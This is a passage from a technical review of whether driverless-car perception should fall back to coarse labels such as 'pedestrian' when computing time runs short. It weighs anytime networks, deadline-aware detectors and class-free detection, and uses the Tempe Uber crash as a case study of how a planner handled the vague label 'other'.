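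In the thin design, removing branches changes the features in every layer, so a larger sub-network can't reuse the work of a smaller one, and driving software needs its budget before it starts. A second version fixes this by dividing the features into slices, each of which depends only on itself and earlier slices. The network can then compute the first slice through all its layers, return an answer, and continue with the next slice if time remains. On ImageNet, this version matched the accuracy of the multi-scale network of Huang and colleagues with up to 43.3% fewer operations. The advantage was greatest at small budgets, while the two full networks performed about equally well.

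Lee and Shin measured those savings in operations because the count doesn't depend on the device. A thin network still has to run its layers one after another, so it may save less time than the count suggests on a graphics processor, which could have computed the missing branches in parallel.

### The experiment on birds

Lee and Shin tested coarse labels on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB-200), a collection of photographs of 200 species. They took the taxonomy from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and used each species and its ancestors up to three steps up. This gave four levels, with 200, 183, 149 and 80 labels. They trained six sub-networks, each with one classifier per level, for a total of 24 classifiers.

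The highest error among the six sub-networks was 68.8% when all of them had to name the species, but 52.5% when the smaller ones could use broader labels.

This is far from usable for any safety purpose, since the label could still be wrong more often than right. The gain comes from making the task easier, not from the network interpreting photographs better. Confusing two species of gull, for example, no longer counts as an error once both have the same label. Lee and Shin call the improvement unsurprising for this reason.

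The coarse labels were also still fairly specific. Going from 200 labels to 183 merges so few species that at least 166 of the 183 labels must each cover a single species. Even the 80 labels at the last level cover only 2.5 species each on average. If they all covered the same number of species, their specificity would be 1 − log 2.5 / log 200, or about 0.83. Deng and colleagues' DARTS could have continued towards "bird" until it reached a required accuracy. Lee and Shin stopped after three steps, and they aimed to keep small sub-networks close to the accuracy of a normally trained full network, not to meet a safety target.

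The absolute figures are outdated. The network dates from 2018, and the researchers set aside 1,000 of the 5,994 training photographs for validation, which left about 25 per species. The more lasting finding is that the extra classifiers did not visibly harm the network's performance.

The experiment also doesn't test an alternative that takes little compute, which is to replace the species that the smallest sub-network predicts with that species' ancestor in the taxonomy. This replacement alone might account for much of the improvement. A fair test would compare the coarse classifiers with the same sub-network's species predictions, either replaced in this way or summed under each ancestor.

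### Whether early layers suit broad classes

If a network separated people from vehicles in its first layers and adults from children in its last, an early exit would be a natural place for a coarse label. Lee and Shin offer some support for this idea, citing earlier work that found a strong correlation between closeness in a taxonomy and visual similarity. If neighbouring classes look alike, many of a weak classifier's mistakes should be between neighbours, and a coarse label covering both would still be correct. In Lee and Shin's experiments, broader labels were also easier to get right.

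That doesn't show that early layers have a particular advantage with broad classes. Broad labels are easier for a full network too, and all of Lee and Shin's sub-networks in the bird experiment had the same depth, so the experiment tested how well narrow networks handle broad labels, not how well the first few layers of a deep network do.

Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest the opposite. They attached classifiers at six evenly spaced depths of two standard networks and found that accuracy depended strongly on depth. In one network, accuracy jumped after the second and fourth classifiers, right after layers that shrink the feature map and so combine information from a larger part of the image. Telling a pedestrian from a rider depends on overall shape, so an exit before those layers may do it poorly. However, the classifiers chose among 100 specific classes, so this test isn't direct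 evidence about broad classes either.

Training a coarse exit could also affect the later layers. Huang and colleagues suspect that an early classifier makes the network learn features that are immediately useful to that classifier and lose information that later layers use. Training an exit only to recognise "pedestrian" does not reward the network for preserving the difference between an adult and a child. Lee and Shin's finding that extra coarse classifiers did no harm is somewhat reassuring, but each of their sub-networks also had a leaf classifier, which depends on such fine distinctions.

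An engineer can check the assumption on the network in question by measuring what share of leaf errors disappears at the next level up. In the hypothetical table above, the small sub-network's error falls from 30% to 12%, which removes 60% of its errors, and the full network's falls from 9% to 3%, which removes 67%. The small sub-network gains more percentage points only because it makes more mistakes, and those mistakes are no more likely than the full network's to stay within the right branch. If the share were higher at the early exits, they would suit broad classes.

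### PRISM

*Beyond All-or-Nothing Perception*, a master's thesis at the University of Liège (Guenfoudi, 2026), applies this idea to driving. It argues that a perception system should give graded answers. In its example, an early warning about some animal on the road is more useful than a late identification of a black cat. The thesis's PRISM task (Perception Refracted Into Staged Multilevel) rewards a system for giving a less detailed answer, rather than none, as time runs short.

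The accompanying dataset contains about 10,000 short sequences from CARLA, a driving simulator. They cover five kinds of danger, twelve weather settings and seven map zones. Every frame records the time left until a collision, a hazard or another event. The simulator provides these times exactly, whereas a real recording would require an estimate of what would have happened.

The time until the dangerous event, rather than a fixed frame rate, sets the budget for each clip. The budget must also leave time for the vehicle to respond. A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes 1.7 seconds to stop, so a label that arrives one second before the collision is too late for the car to stop in time.

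Guenfoudi built three cascades, sequences of classifiers that go from cheap, general answers to expensive, detailed ones:

| Cascade | How it produces the levels |
|---|---|
| A_baseline | a separate model for each level |
| E_shared | one image encoder shared by the cheap levels |
| G_branchy | a network with early exits that answers sooner on frames where it is confident |

The first design produces coarse answers with less time and compute, because a small model can handle the broadest level alone. More detailed answers involve repeated work, because each further model starts again from the image. If three models took 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds, the most detailed answer would arrive after 70 milliseconds. Sharing an encoder avoids some of this repetition, and a network with exits can avoid more.

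The thesis tested the cascades on 1,796 clips with two execution strategies, "Always First" and "Continued". Judging by their names, Always First starts every frame at the first level, and Continued starts where the last frame stopped. Guenfoudi scored the results under five presets that prioritize different qualities, as different applications might. The thesis recommends G_branchy with the Continued strategy, which was the strongest of the three cascades and beat A_baseline on all five presets. The abstract doesn't give the scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

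PRISM is closer to the example of the child at the kerb than the bird experiment is, because it links the level of detail to the time before a danger. But it is a master's thesis without peer review, and its training and testing used simulated images. Even if the simulator can generate rain and fog, a network that recognises simulated pedestrians may do worse with real ones. The result justifies repeating the comparison on recorded drives, but it doesn't show that such a cascade is ready for a vehicle.

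### What deadline-aware detectors give up

Most recent systems that adapt to a deadline keep their classes and save time in other ways. *CF-DETR* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of image patches a detector processes. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2025) lets a detector stop at different depths. TimelyNet, by Chen and colleagues, changes the size of the network. An older lidar detector by Soyyigit and colleagues skips whole groups of classes.

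| System | What it reduces | Measured range | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-DETR (Shin and colleagues) | patches and image regions | 129 ms at 56.9% accuracy to 226 ms at 72.9% | small objects |
| AnytimeYOLO (Kuhse and colleagues) | depth | exits at most 2.2 ms apart in a 10 ms detector | objects not yet found |
| TimelyNet (Chen and colleagues) | size of the image encoder | driving pipeline from 41.1 ms upwards | precision of the driving |
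| Anytime-Lidar (Soyyigit and colleagues) | depth and class groups | 30.9 to 107.9 ms after the first stage | new objects in skipped groups |

The "coarse" in CF-DETR's name refers to image patches, and an object such as a child still gets a leaf label when it is found in the coarse stage. The detector is a transformer, a type of network that compares every patch of an image with every other patch, so the computation it needs rises quickly with the number of patches. It first processes the whole image with few patches and accepts the objects it finds with high confidence. If many uncertain candidates remain, it divides only the regions around them into finer patches. This kept even the hardest frames below 6,000 fine patches, while the full detector uses more than 10,000.

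This works because large objects need few patches. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, cutting the number of patches from 11,394 to 795 lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 78.5% for the largest objects and from 58.4% to 28.4% for objects of around 1,000 pixels. CF-DETR therefore treats objects larger than 16,384 pixels as safety-critical and guarantees that the first stage will finish in time for them.

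Size is a poor measure of danger when the object is a person. A pedestrian whose box is 200 pixels tall and 80 wide covers 16,000 pixels and would just miss the threshold. A child at the same distance would miss it by more, while a car would probably pass. A broad class such as "vulnerable road user" could help decide which small objects to send to the second stage, but the scheduler uses only confidence and size.

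The timing guarantee relies on a standard calculation. For each camera, the longest possible response time *R* is the smallest solution of

*R* = *C* + *B* + Σₕ ⌈*R*/*T*ₕ⌉ *C*ₕ,

where *C* is the longest running time of that camera's first stage, *B* is the longest wait for a lower-priority camera that has already started, and the sum adds the work of every higher-priority camera *h*, which repeats every *T*ₕ milliseconds. One experiment had two cameras on an embedded computer, with new frames every 280 and 420 milliseconds. The first stage took at most 139.7 milliseconds. The higher-priority camera might have to wait 139.7 milliseconds and then run for another 139.7, which makes 279.4 and just meets its deadline. The second stage runs only if it will finish before the next first stage is due.

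A car at 15 metres per second travels 4.2 metres in 280 milliseconds, so meeting this deadline doesn't make the system fast enough for that speed. The guarantee also holds only if 139.7 milliseconds is a true maximum. Shin and colleagues took this figure from 1,000 measurements and assumed suitable safety margins, because a rare delay might not appear in such a sample.

CF-DETR was also tested in a one-tenth-scale car that drove towards an obstacle at about half a metre per second. It stopped the car in all ten trials, on average 0.88 metres from the obstacle. With the unmodified detector, the car hit the obstacle every time. The comparison shows that a late answer can be worse than a less accurate one, but it didn't include a small detector that always finished on time, which might also have stopped the car.

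AnytimeYOLO adds exits to the YOLO family of detectors. An ordinary medium-sized version takes about 10 milliseconds on a server graphics processor and produces no results until it finishes. With 15 partial exits, the longest gap between results is 2.2 milliseconds, and final accuracy falls only from 67.6% to 67.3%. A rearranged version, which processes three image scales side by side instead of one after the other, reduces the longest gap to 1.6 milliseconds and gives better early results, but its final accuracy is 65.7%.

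Stopping early mainly reduces the number of objects the detector finds. Missing an object is a more basic failure than labelling it too specifically, because no choice of class helps with a child who isn't on the object list. A vehicle with such a detector would still need something like Autoware's unlabelled obstacle points to avoid hitting objects the detector missed.

Interrupting the computation is difficult because a program normally sends a graphics processor a long queue of operations that it can't then cancel. Kuhse and colleagues propose dividing the network into chunks and checking for an interruption after each one, which makes a complete run slower. Each exit also has its own layers. If the software runs them only after the interruption, it needs extra time when little is left. It can run them in advance instead, but many exits can take more computation than the network itself.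 The reported timings are based on running the exit layers after the interruption, and they exclude exits that the detector doesn't use.

TimelyNet trains one large network from which it can extract many smaller ones without retraining. Before each driving decision, a lookup table and a small generative network each supply a version that should meet the deadline. The system runs the one with fewer parameters, which is more likely to finish in time. Choosing a version takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for an earlier search method. In simulation, TimelyNet had no collisions and spent the least time in the wrong lane of all the systems tested. But it turns images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, so it produces no object labels that could be made coarser.

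Soyyigit and colleagues' detector comes closest to reducing the set of classes. When time is short, it skips some of its six heads and fills the gaps by moving earlier detections to where the objects should be now. Its scheduler gives priority to heads that recently found many objects with high confidence and heads that haven't run for a while. A head that has been skipped for a set number of frames gets special priority.

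Skipping some heads can be better on average than running a shallower network for all classes. With one of its three backbone blocks and all six heads, the detector takes 78.2 milliseconds and reaches 80.6% of its full accuracy. With two blocks and four heads, it takes 76.8 milliseconds and reaches 88.2%. Presumably much of this result comes from projecting earlier detections into the current frame. Projection can't help with a child who has just stepped out from behind a parked van, because there is no earlier detection to project. If the pedestrian head is off in that frame, the detector misses the child, whereas a head for a broader class might have reported a "vulnerable road user".

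### One light model that always finishes

The simplest alternative is a single small network that always meets the shortest deadline. Chen and colleagues say current driving systems tend to take this approach. The design has no exits, scheduler or rules for choosing a level. Engineers have only one model to test and one set of scores to calibrate, and the vehicle's behaviour doesn't change with the load on its processor.

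The light model can also be more accurate at its own budget. Huang and colleagues note that if execution always ends after the first network in a sequence, a network trained for exactly that budget is the best choice, because its accuracy isn't compromised for later ones. In the CIFAR-10 results, the thinnest sub-network had an error of 12.9% after joint training, compared with about 11.7% when trained alone.

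Whether this outweighs the benefit of using spare time depends on how often time is short. In the same experiment, the full network had an error of 7.2%. If a fraction *p* of images allowed only the thinnest sub-network and the rest allowed the full one, the average error would be

12.9*p* + 7.2(1 − *p*) percent.

This stays below the light model's 11.7% until *p* reaches about 0.79, so on this measure the light model is better only if time is short for most images. An adaptive system short of time for one image in ten would average 7.8%.

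However, an average can hide poor performance on the frames that matter most. Crowded scenes and sudden events use up computing time, so an adaptive system is likely to run its weakest sub-network when a mistake is most dangerous. On those frames, the light model would have been about one point better. The adaptive system does better on easier frames, although a better label for a distant pedestrian on a quiet road may also give the vehicle more time to prepare.

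As a compromise, a system can run a light network on every frame and then a larger one if time allows, but this repeats work. Kuhse and colleagues compared their detector, a single network with exits, with three separate detectors of increasing size run in sequence. Their detector reached equal accuracy in half the time, but the test used batches of 128 images, which a vehicle wouldn't collect before responding. CF-DETR avoids some of the repetition by keeping the first stage's results for the parts of the image that it doesn't refine.

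A light model can also return coarse labels. Climbing the taxonomy using its scores takes almost no extra compute and gives "pedestrian" when the model can't separate adults from children. The same network runs on every frame, so its errors don't depend on the budget. An engineer could also train it on the broad classes alone, if the planner never uses the difference between an adult and a child. A fair trial of an adaptive system would therefore compare it with a light model that can return coarse labels, at the same deadline and permitted error rate.

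## Whether a coarse label is safer than no label

A coarse label is worth returning only if the vehicle can drive more safely with it than without it. That depends on the planner as much as on the classifier, because the same label can cause one planner to slow the vehicle and another to maintain its speed.

### Five possible outputs

Suppose the detector has found the child at the kerb, so the planner already has a position, a size and, after a few frames, a velocity. The classifier can then add one of five things:

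| Output | Example | What the planner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong leaf | "van" | apply the rules for vans, with no sign that they don't fit |
| Late leaf | "child", after the deadline | plan this frame without a class and use the label in later frames |
| Coarse label | "pedestrian" | choose a response that is safe for adults and children |
| Prediction set | "child or cyclist" | forecast a path for each and choose a plan that is safe for both |
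| Abstention | "object" | apply a default based on position, size and velocity |

The danger of a wrong leaf label depends on the planner's rules. If the planner has a single pedestrian class, labeling a child "adult" makes no difference, but labeling the child "van" could lead the planner to treat the child as a parked vehicle.

A delay in producing the leaf label matters little if the object stays in view. At ten frames per second, a child visible for three seconds appears in 30 frames, and a label that misses the first deadline can still help in later frames. The delay matters far more if the child steps out from behind a parked van one second before a possible collision. Guenfoudi's case for graded answers is strongest in such short encounters.

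One option is to act on a prediction set only when it has exactly one member. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) applies this rule to software that sorts network-attack alerts, and leaves every other alert to a human analyst. A driverless car has nobody who can take over within 100 milliseconds, so its planner also needs a response to larger sets.

When a classifier abstains, the object stays on the object list, unlike in a missed detection. The planner's response then depends on its default for objects without a class. Autoware's planner can stop for unlabelled obstacle points, while Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had a very different default.

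### The Tempe crash

According to the NTSB's final report, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) in the right-hand lane at night, and the woman was crossing from its left to its right. The software classified objects as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "bicyclist", and used "other" for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
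| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

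The predictions kept reverting to "stationary" because the software erased the pedestrian's tracking history each time it changed her class, and treated "other" objects as stationary. It ignored such objects unless they were directly in the car's path. When she began to enter that path, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

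The car's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

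The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, braking at once instead of waiting one second would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under Uber's limits. Uber later raised its limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 metres per second cubed, and the same calculation with that limit gives an impact speed of about 23 mph. Under the original limits, the one-second wait did less harm than the four seconds of wrong path predictions before it.

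The label "other" was correct, but the planner treated it as meaning that the object would not move. A coarse label can therefore be more harmful than a specific one if the planner treats objects with that label as stationary. A safer default would have kept the pedestrian's earlier positions and used them to predict that she would continue across the road.

Coarse labels alone would not have fixed this. In the running taxonomy, only the root class contains both vehicles and pedestrians, so the correct fallback for the early "vehicle" labels would have been "object", and the software already treated unknown objects as stationary. The "bicycle" label at 2.6 seconds could have been replaced with the correct label "vulnerable road user", but this would have helped only if the planner predicted that such a person would cross the road.

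Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software and told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 metres, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The replay was Uber's own simulation, and it doesn't show how much any one change helped, because the new version retained tracking history, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and included other changes.

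Several causes of the crash were unrelated to labels. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier and rarely reviewed video of the remaining operators. It had no safety division or corporate safety plan.

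Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The investigators noted that the woman had crossed illegally in front of an approaching vehicle, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

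### The argument for a coarse fallback

The case for returning a coarse label instead of abstaining has four premises:

1. A true coarse label carries information that the planner can use.
2. The label arrives in time.
3. The planner has a safe response to it.
4. That response suits every class beneath the label.

Any of the four premises can fail, but if they all hold, the coarse label should be at least as good as abstention, because the planner can ignore a label that doesn't help.

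### What a true coarse label adds

In an example from Goren and colleagues, a classifier examines a brain scan and assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant types of tumour. A system that must name the type or abstain would abstain, even though the tumour is 99% likely to be malignant. The label "malignant" is enough to start urgent care, because that decision does not depend on the type.

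*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) argues that simple, fast decisions on trains should depend only on whether an obstacle is present, because machine-learned obstacle classification is not yet ready for licensing. Its tests represent every obstacle as a cube with edges between 0.5 and 3 metres. This suits a train, which can only brake for an obstacle on the track. A road vehicle can also steer, so an obstacle's position and velocity may not be enough without its class.

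A car passes many people and objects that it shouldn't stop for. A child standing at the kerb and a litter bin both have zero velocity, but the label "pedestrian" gives the planner a reason to slow down before the child moves. This is the best argument against relying on position and velocity alone. The label adds much less once the child is running into the road.

The label may also be false, and the harm then depends on how the planner uses it. If labels can only make the car more careful than its default for unknown objects, calling a litter bin a "vulnerable road user" causes a short delay. But if labels can also make the car less careful, calling a child a "motor vehicle" could remove a safety margin that the car would have kept with no label. An engineer could require stronger evidence for labels that reduce the car's caution than for labels that increase it.

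### Whether it arrives in time

A car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* must start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would otherwise reach an obstacle. In the Tempe crash, at 19.3 metres per second and with braking of 7 metres per second squared, that minimum was 1.4 seconds. Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up raised the minimum to about two seconds. The system first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then the car could not stop in time, whatever the label was.

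A coarse label would probably save much less time than was lost in the Tempe delay. If a smaller network produces a label 50 milliseconds sooner, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has one more metre to brake. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared that is one metre short of the distance it needs will hit the obstacle at about 3.7 metres per second. The gain is larger if the full network would otherwise miss its deadline and return nothing for that frame.

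Getting a coarse label earlier is useful only if the planner can respond immediately. If the planner waits for several matching labels or for its next planning cycle, the car may not brake any earlier.

### Whether the planner has a safe response

The Tempe crash is the clearest example of a planner without a safe response to a vague class. A milder form of the assumption behind it is common. *MVSTF* (2026), which separates moving from static objects in lidar scans, notes that autonomous systems often expect most of their surroundings to stay still. That is often wrong in cities, and the error can corrupt maps and even lead to collisions.

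Assuming the worst about anything vaguely labelled can also be dangerous. *Don't double it* (2026) discusses vehicles that plan for the highest possible risk from road users hidden behind other objects. Such a vehicle can drive so cautiously that it causes deadlocks in dense traffic, or become dangerous because other drivers can't predict it. A car that braked hard for every "object" would probably have similar problems, although vaguely labelled road users aren't the same as hidden ones.

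While it waits for a better label, a planner can lift off the accelerator, move slightly away from the kerb or prepare the brakes instead of making an emergency stop. These actions cause little disruption if the object turns out to be harmless, and they help most when they start early. The argument for falling back on a coarse label is therefore stronger for a figure 60 metres ahead than for one 10 metres ahead, where only hard braking may help.

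### Whether one response suits every class

A response to a coarse label is safe only if it is safe for every leaf beneath it. If safe(*y*) is the set of plans that are safe when the object is *y*, the plans that are safe for a coarse label *v* are

safe(*v*) = ⋂ safe(*y*), over all leaves *y* under *v*.

The symbol ⋂ means that a plan must belong to every set. Each step up the taxonomy adds leaves, so the set of allowed plans can only stay the same or shrink.

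Suppose the car will pass the figure at the kerb in 1.5 seconds. By then, an adult walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover about 2.3 metres, a child running at 3 metres per second could cover 4.5, and a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second could cover 9. If the label is "pedestrian", the car must allow for 4.5 metres, as it would for "child", because the figure could be a child. If the label is "vulnerable road user", the figure could also be a cyclist, so the car must allow for 9 metres. Few streets have that much room, so the car would have to slow down.

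At the root of the taxonomy, there may be no plan that suits every object the label covers. Stopping is sensible if the object is a child ahead, but not if it is a truck closing in from behind.

The planner can reduce this problem with coarse labels by using measured position and velocity to narrow down the behaviours the label allows. A figure that has stood still for two seconds isn't a cyclist already moving at 6 metres per second, so the planner can rule out most of the 9 metres, though it still has to allow for a child who starts to run.

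### Grouping classes by required response

Taxonomies usually group classes by meaning, but a planner would do better with groups that require the same response. Three properties matter most: how the object is likely to move, how badly a collision would injure the person, and how far the object travels before it can stop. One plausible way to group the eight leaves of the running taxonomy is:

| Property | Groups |
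|---|---|
| Likely motion | may change direction suddenly: adult, child, scooter rider; usually follows the lane: cyclist, car, van, truck, bus |
| Vulnerability | unprotected: adult, child, cyclist, scooter rider; protected: car, van, truck, bus |
| Stopping distance | very short: adult, child; medium: cyclist, scooter rider, car, van; long: truck, bus |

The vulnerability groups match the first split in the example taxonomy, between vulnerable road users and motor vehicles. The other two properties divide the classes differently. A cyclist belongs with cars by likely motion but with pedestrians by vulnerability, so no single tree suits all three properties. An engineer has to decide which mistake matters most and put the split that helps avoid it at the top.

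*ROD-Dataset* (2026) chooses its 25 classes by what a pedestrian looking at a phone must react to. One group, moving hazards that require immediate avoidance, includes cars, buses, bicycles, people and dogs. The pedestrian gets out of the way of a bus or a dog, but a car's planner would need to tell them apart, so a taxonomy based on responses can't simply be reused for a different user or machine.

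Grouping classes by the response they call for can also reduce the accuracy gained from a coarse label, because the grouped classes may look nothing alike. A dog and a child may both run into the road, but if a classifier rarely confuses them, putting them in one class adds little accuracy.

Switching taxonomies is easy if the classifier outputs a probability for every leaf, because a program can sum the same probabilities under a different tree and calibrate a new threshold. A small network trained only on broad classes can't be switched this way, because its groups are fixed during training.

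### Errors that merging hides

Merging two classes lowers the measured error even if the classifier stays exactly the same. Li sets out the accounting. Every mistake of the underlying classifier ends up in one of three places:

*B* = *R* + *D* + *M*,

where *B* is the classifier's error rate on the most specific labels, *R* is the share of inputs on which the system acts and still counts as wrong, *D* is the share of mistakes it avoids by abstaining, and *M* is the share that a broader label turns into correct answers. Li calls *M* semantic masking. If the system acts on the same inputs before and after the merger, the error rate falls by exactly *M*.

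The same counting applies to the Climbing rule. When the most likely leaf is wrong, the answer remains a hierarchical error, becomes a correct coarse label, or reaches the root.

Suppose a road-user classifier always returns a leaf and makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 objects, of which 50 are children:

| Mistake | Objects | Still an error with four classes? |
|---|---|---|
| child labelled "adult" | 30 | no |
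| adult labelled "child" | 10 | no |
| cyclist and scooter rider confused | 10 | no |
| car and van, or truck and bus, confused | 30 | no |
| confusion between these groups | 20 | yes |

Replacing the leaf classes with "pedestrian", "rider", "light" and "heavy" lowers the error rate from 10% to 2% without improving the network. The errors this removes include the misclassification of 30 of the 50 children. If the planner treats every pedestrian as a possible child, those errors don't matter. If it treats every pedestrian as an adult, the 30 children are at the same risk as before, but the 2% error rate no longer includes their misclassification.

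Li also proves that the coarse error rate does not limit how high the fine error rate can be. On a test set of children, a classifier that called every child "adult" would make no errors at the "pedestrian" level but would be wrong every time at the leaf level.

Li found almost no masking. A classifier trained on specific types of network attack and tested on 47,425 alerts had a masked share of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one alert, at a 5% error target. Its rare mistakes were mostly between types in different broad categories. Classification errors among road users may well follow a different pattern, because adults and children look alike and share a parent class, so the small effect Li measured can't be assumed for driving, although the same accounting applies.

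A coarse error rate leaves out confusion between the classes that were merged, so evaluations should report that confusion alongside it for each merged class. This requires test images with leaf labels, even if the vehicle outputs only coarser ones. If annotators marked every person only as "pedestrian", nobody can calculate how many children the classifier mistook for adults.

### Detecting obstacles without classes

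The main alternative to a coarse label is to detect obstacles without naming them. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates which contain something. Class-free motion estimation compares successive scans to estimate each region's velocity. A planner could use both estimates even for an object that no taxonomy includes.

Objects missing from the training data are a weakness of broad classes. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained networks to assign every pixel of a street image to a class, then tested them on 1,111 images of road obstacles that were absent from the training data. With only three broad classes, two standard networks labelled 60.2% and 69.4% of the obstacle pixels as traversable ground. The paper's own method reduced this to 35.0%. The networks learned from only 200 images, so these figures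 probably overstate the problem for a commercial system, but a classifier can still mistake an obstacle for road when its classes are broad.

Many occupancy models also assign a class to each voxel, and they too have trouble with unfamiliar objects. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, built a model that flags unknown objects with an AuROC of 65.5%. AuROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown example gets a higher anomaly score than a known one, so guessing would give 50%. *ProOOD* (2026) argues that the difficulty is tied to some known classes being rare in the training data. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, released a lidar dataset of unexpected road objects and also found that detecting them was hard for the models they adapted.

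These results measure whether software can tell that an object is unfamiliar. A planner that avoids every occupied voxel doesn't need that ability, but it does need accurate occupancy predictions. *OC-SOP* (Cao and Behnke, 2025) reports that camera-based occupancy prediction is especially weak on moving foreground objects. Adding information from an object detector improved the results considerably, so knowledge about kinds of object can help even in predicting which space is occupied.

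Motion estimation has a similar gap. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes methods that estimate motion for every region of a scene, but notes that most networks that estimate scene flow, the movement of each point between two scans, are too slow for real-time driving.

*Toward Scalable, Flexible Scene Flow for Point Clouds* (2025) also found that leading scene-flow methods failed on pedestrians and cyclists, the road users who most need accurate motion estimates, even though the methods are accurate to within centimetres by standard measures. In one example with two pedestrians who returned unusually many lidar points, only one of the methods detected their movement. Average scores obscured these failures because small objects contribute only a tiny fraction of the moving points. The proposed remedy is to score each class separately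 and give rare classes more weight in training. Even methods that don't use classes on the road therefore need class labels during development.

Newer methods have made some progress. *HilDA* (2026) shows a scene in which its lidar model recovers a pedestrian's motion that an earlier model missed. *CorrelationFlow* (2026) needs no training. It groups neighbouring lidar points into objects and finds the shift between scans that best aligns each object's outline, seen from above. In its examples, it followed a fast truck more accurately than two trained methods. Both comparisons use selected examples, and the truck is a much easier target than a child.

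Class-free detection is the better safeguard when the classifier fails or the object is unfamiliar, because it doesn't depend on the right label. But a vehicle still needs the label "pedestrian" to anticipate that a child who is standing still may move. It can use class-free detection by default for every object and use coarse labels to add caution. That would also have been a better way to handle the label "other" in the Tempe crash.

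### Labels that flicker between levels

A system that adjusts its labels to uncertainty or available time will often change an object's label from frame to frame. It might label the child at the kerb "child" in one frame, "pedestrian" in the next and then "child" again. These labels don't contradict each other, but software like Uber's would lose the child's movement history each time the label changed.

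In the Tempe crash, the label alternated between "vehicle" and the root for about a second. The crash shows that a system should keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, but it can't show how often such alternation causes harm.

The taxonomy can help separate harmless label changes from contradictions. If one label contains the other, as "pedestrian" contains "child", the classifier has only become more or less specific. A change from "child" to "cyclist" is a contradiction, and the tracker could output the smallest class that contains both, "vulnerable road user", until the labels stop changing.

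Using two thresholds is a simple way to reduce flicker. Suppose the probability of "child" is 0.58, 0.62 and 0.59 in three frames. With a single threshold of 0.60, the label changes twice. If the system switches to "child" only above 0.70 and leaves it only below 0.50, the label stays the same. An error bound calibrated on single frames isn't guaranteed to hold under this rule, because the label now depends on earlier frames.

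Combining the probabilities from several frames can also make the label more stable, but it can create false confidence. If each frame gives "child" a probability of 60% and "adult" 40%, treating ten frames as independent evidence raises the probability of "child" to 98%. That is too high if the frames are nearly identical images of a distant person, because ten such images don't contain ten times as much information as one.

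The planner can reduce the risk from any remaining flicker in the labels. If its response to "pedestrian" is safe for children, a change from "child" to "pedestrian" never makes the car drive less cautiously, but a change from "pedestrian" to "adult" might. The planner could therefore increase caution immediately but wait for several frames with consistent labels before reducing it.

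## What vehicle rules and standards require when perception falls short

Vehicle rules concern how a car drives more than what its classifier outputs. They require manufacturers to plan for times when part of the system can't work normally. Engineers call a planned move to reduced but still safe operation "graceful degradation." A coarse label can help a car make that move, but only if the car also changes how it drives.

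### Degrading a label and degrading a vehicle

A classifier degrades by returning "pedestrian" instead of "child", a perception function by, for example, tracking objects out to 60 metres instead of 150, and a vehicle by slowing down, leaving wider clearances or stopping.

Each of these can happen without the others. The classifier can return "vulnerable road user", which gives the planner less information, while the car keeps its speed and clearances. A car that loses one of its lidars may slow down even though the classifier still gives every object a leaf label, the most specific kind in the taxonomy.

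A small change in speed can make up for a late label. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it stops in 16.1 metres. If an overloaded computer delays braking by 400 milliseconds, the car travels another 5.6 metres. At 42 km/h, it would stop within the original 16.1 metres despite the delay. But slowing by 8 km/h takes about a second of gentle braking, which is longer than the overload lasts. The car would have to slow down as the load on its computer rises, perhaps on the approach to a crowded crossing, because a coarse label that appears only once the computer is overloaded comes too late to trigger the slowdown.

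The planner therefore needs other inputs, such as the computer's load, how long labels have been coarse, and whether detection and tracking still work. A manufacturer might combine them like this:

| Condition | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|
| one object has a coarse label for less than half a second | keep the speed, use the clearance for the most demanding class under the label |
| several objects have coarse labels for more than a second | slow to 30 km/h |
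| detection or tracking has stopped | stop in the safest place within reach |

The coarse label appears in two of the three rows, and in neither does it determine the response alone.

### The UN rules of June 2026

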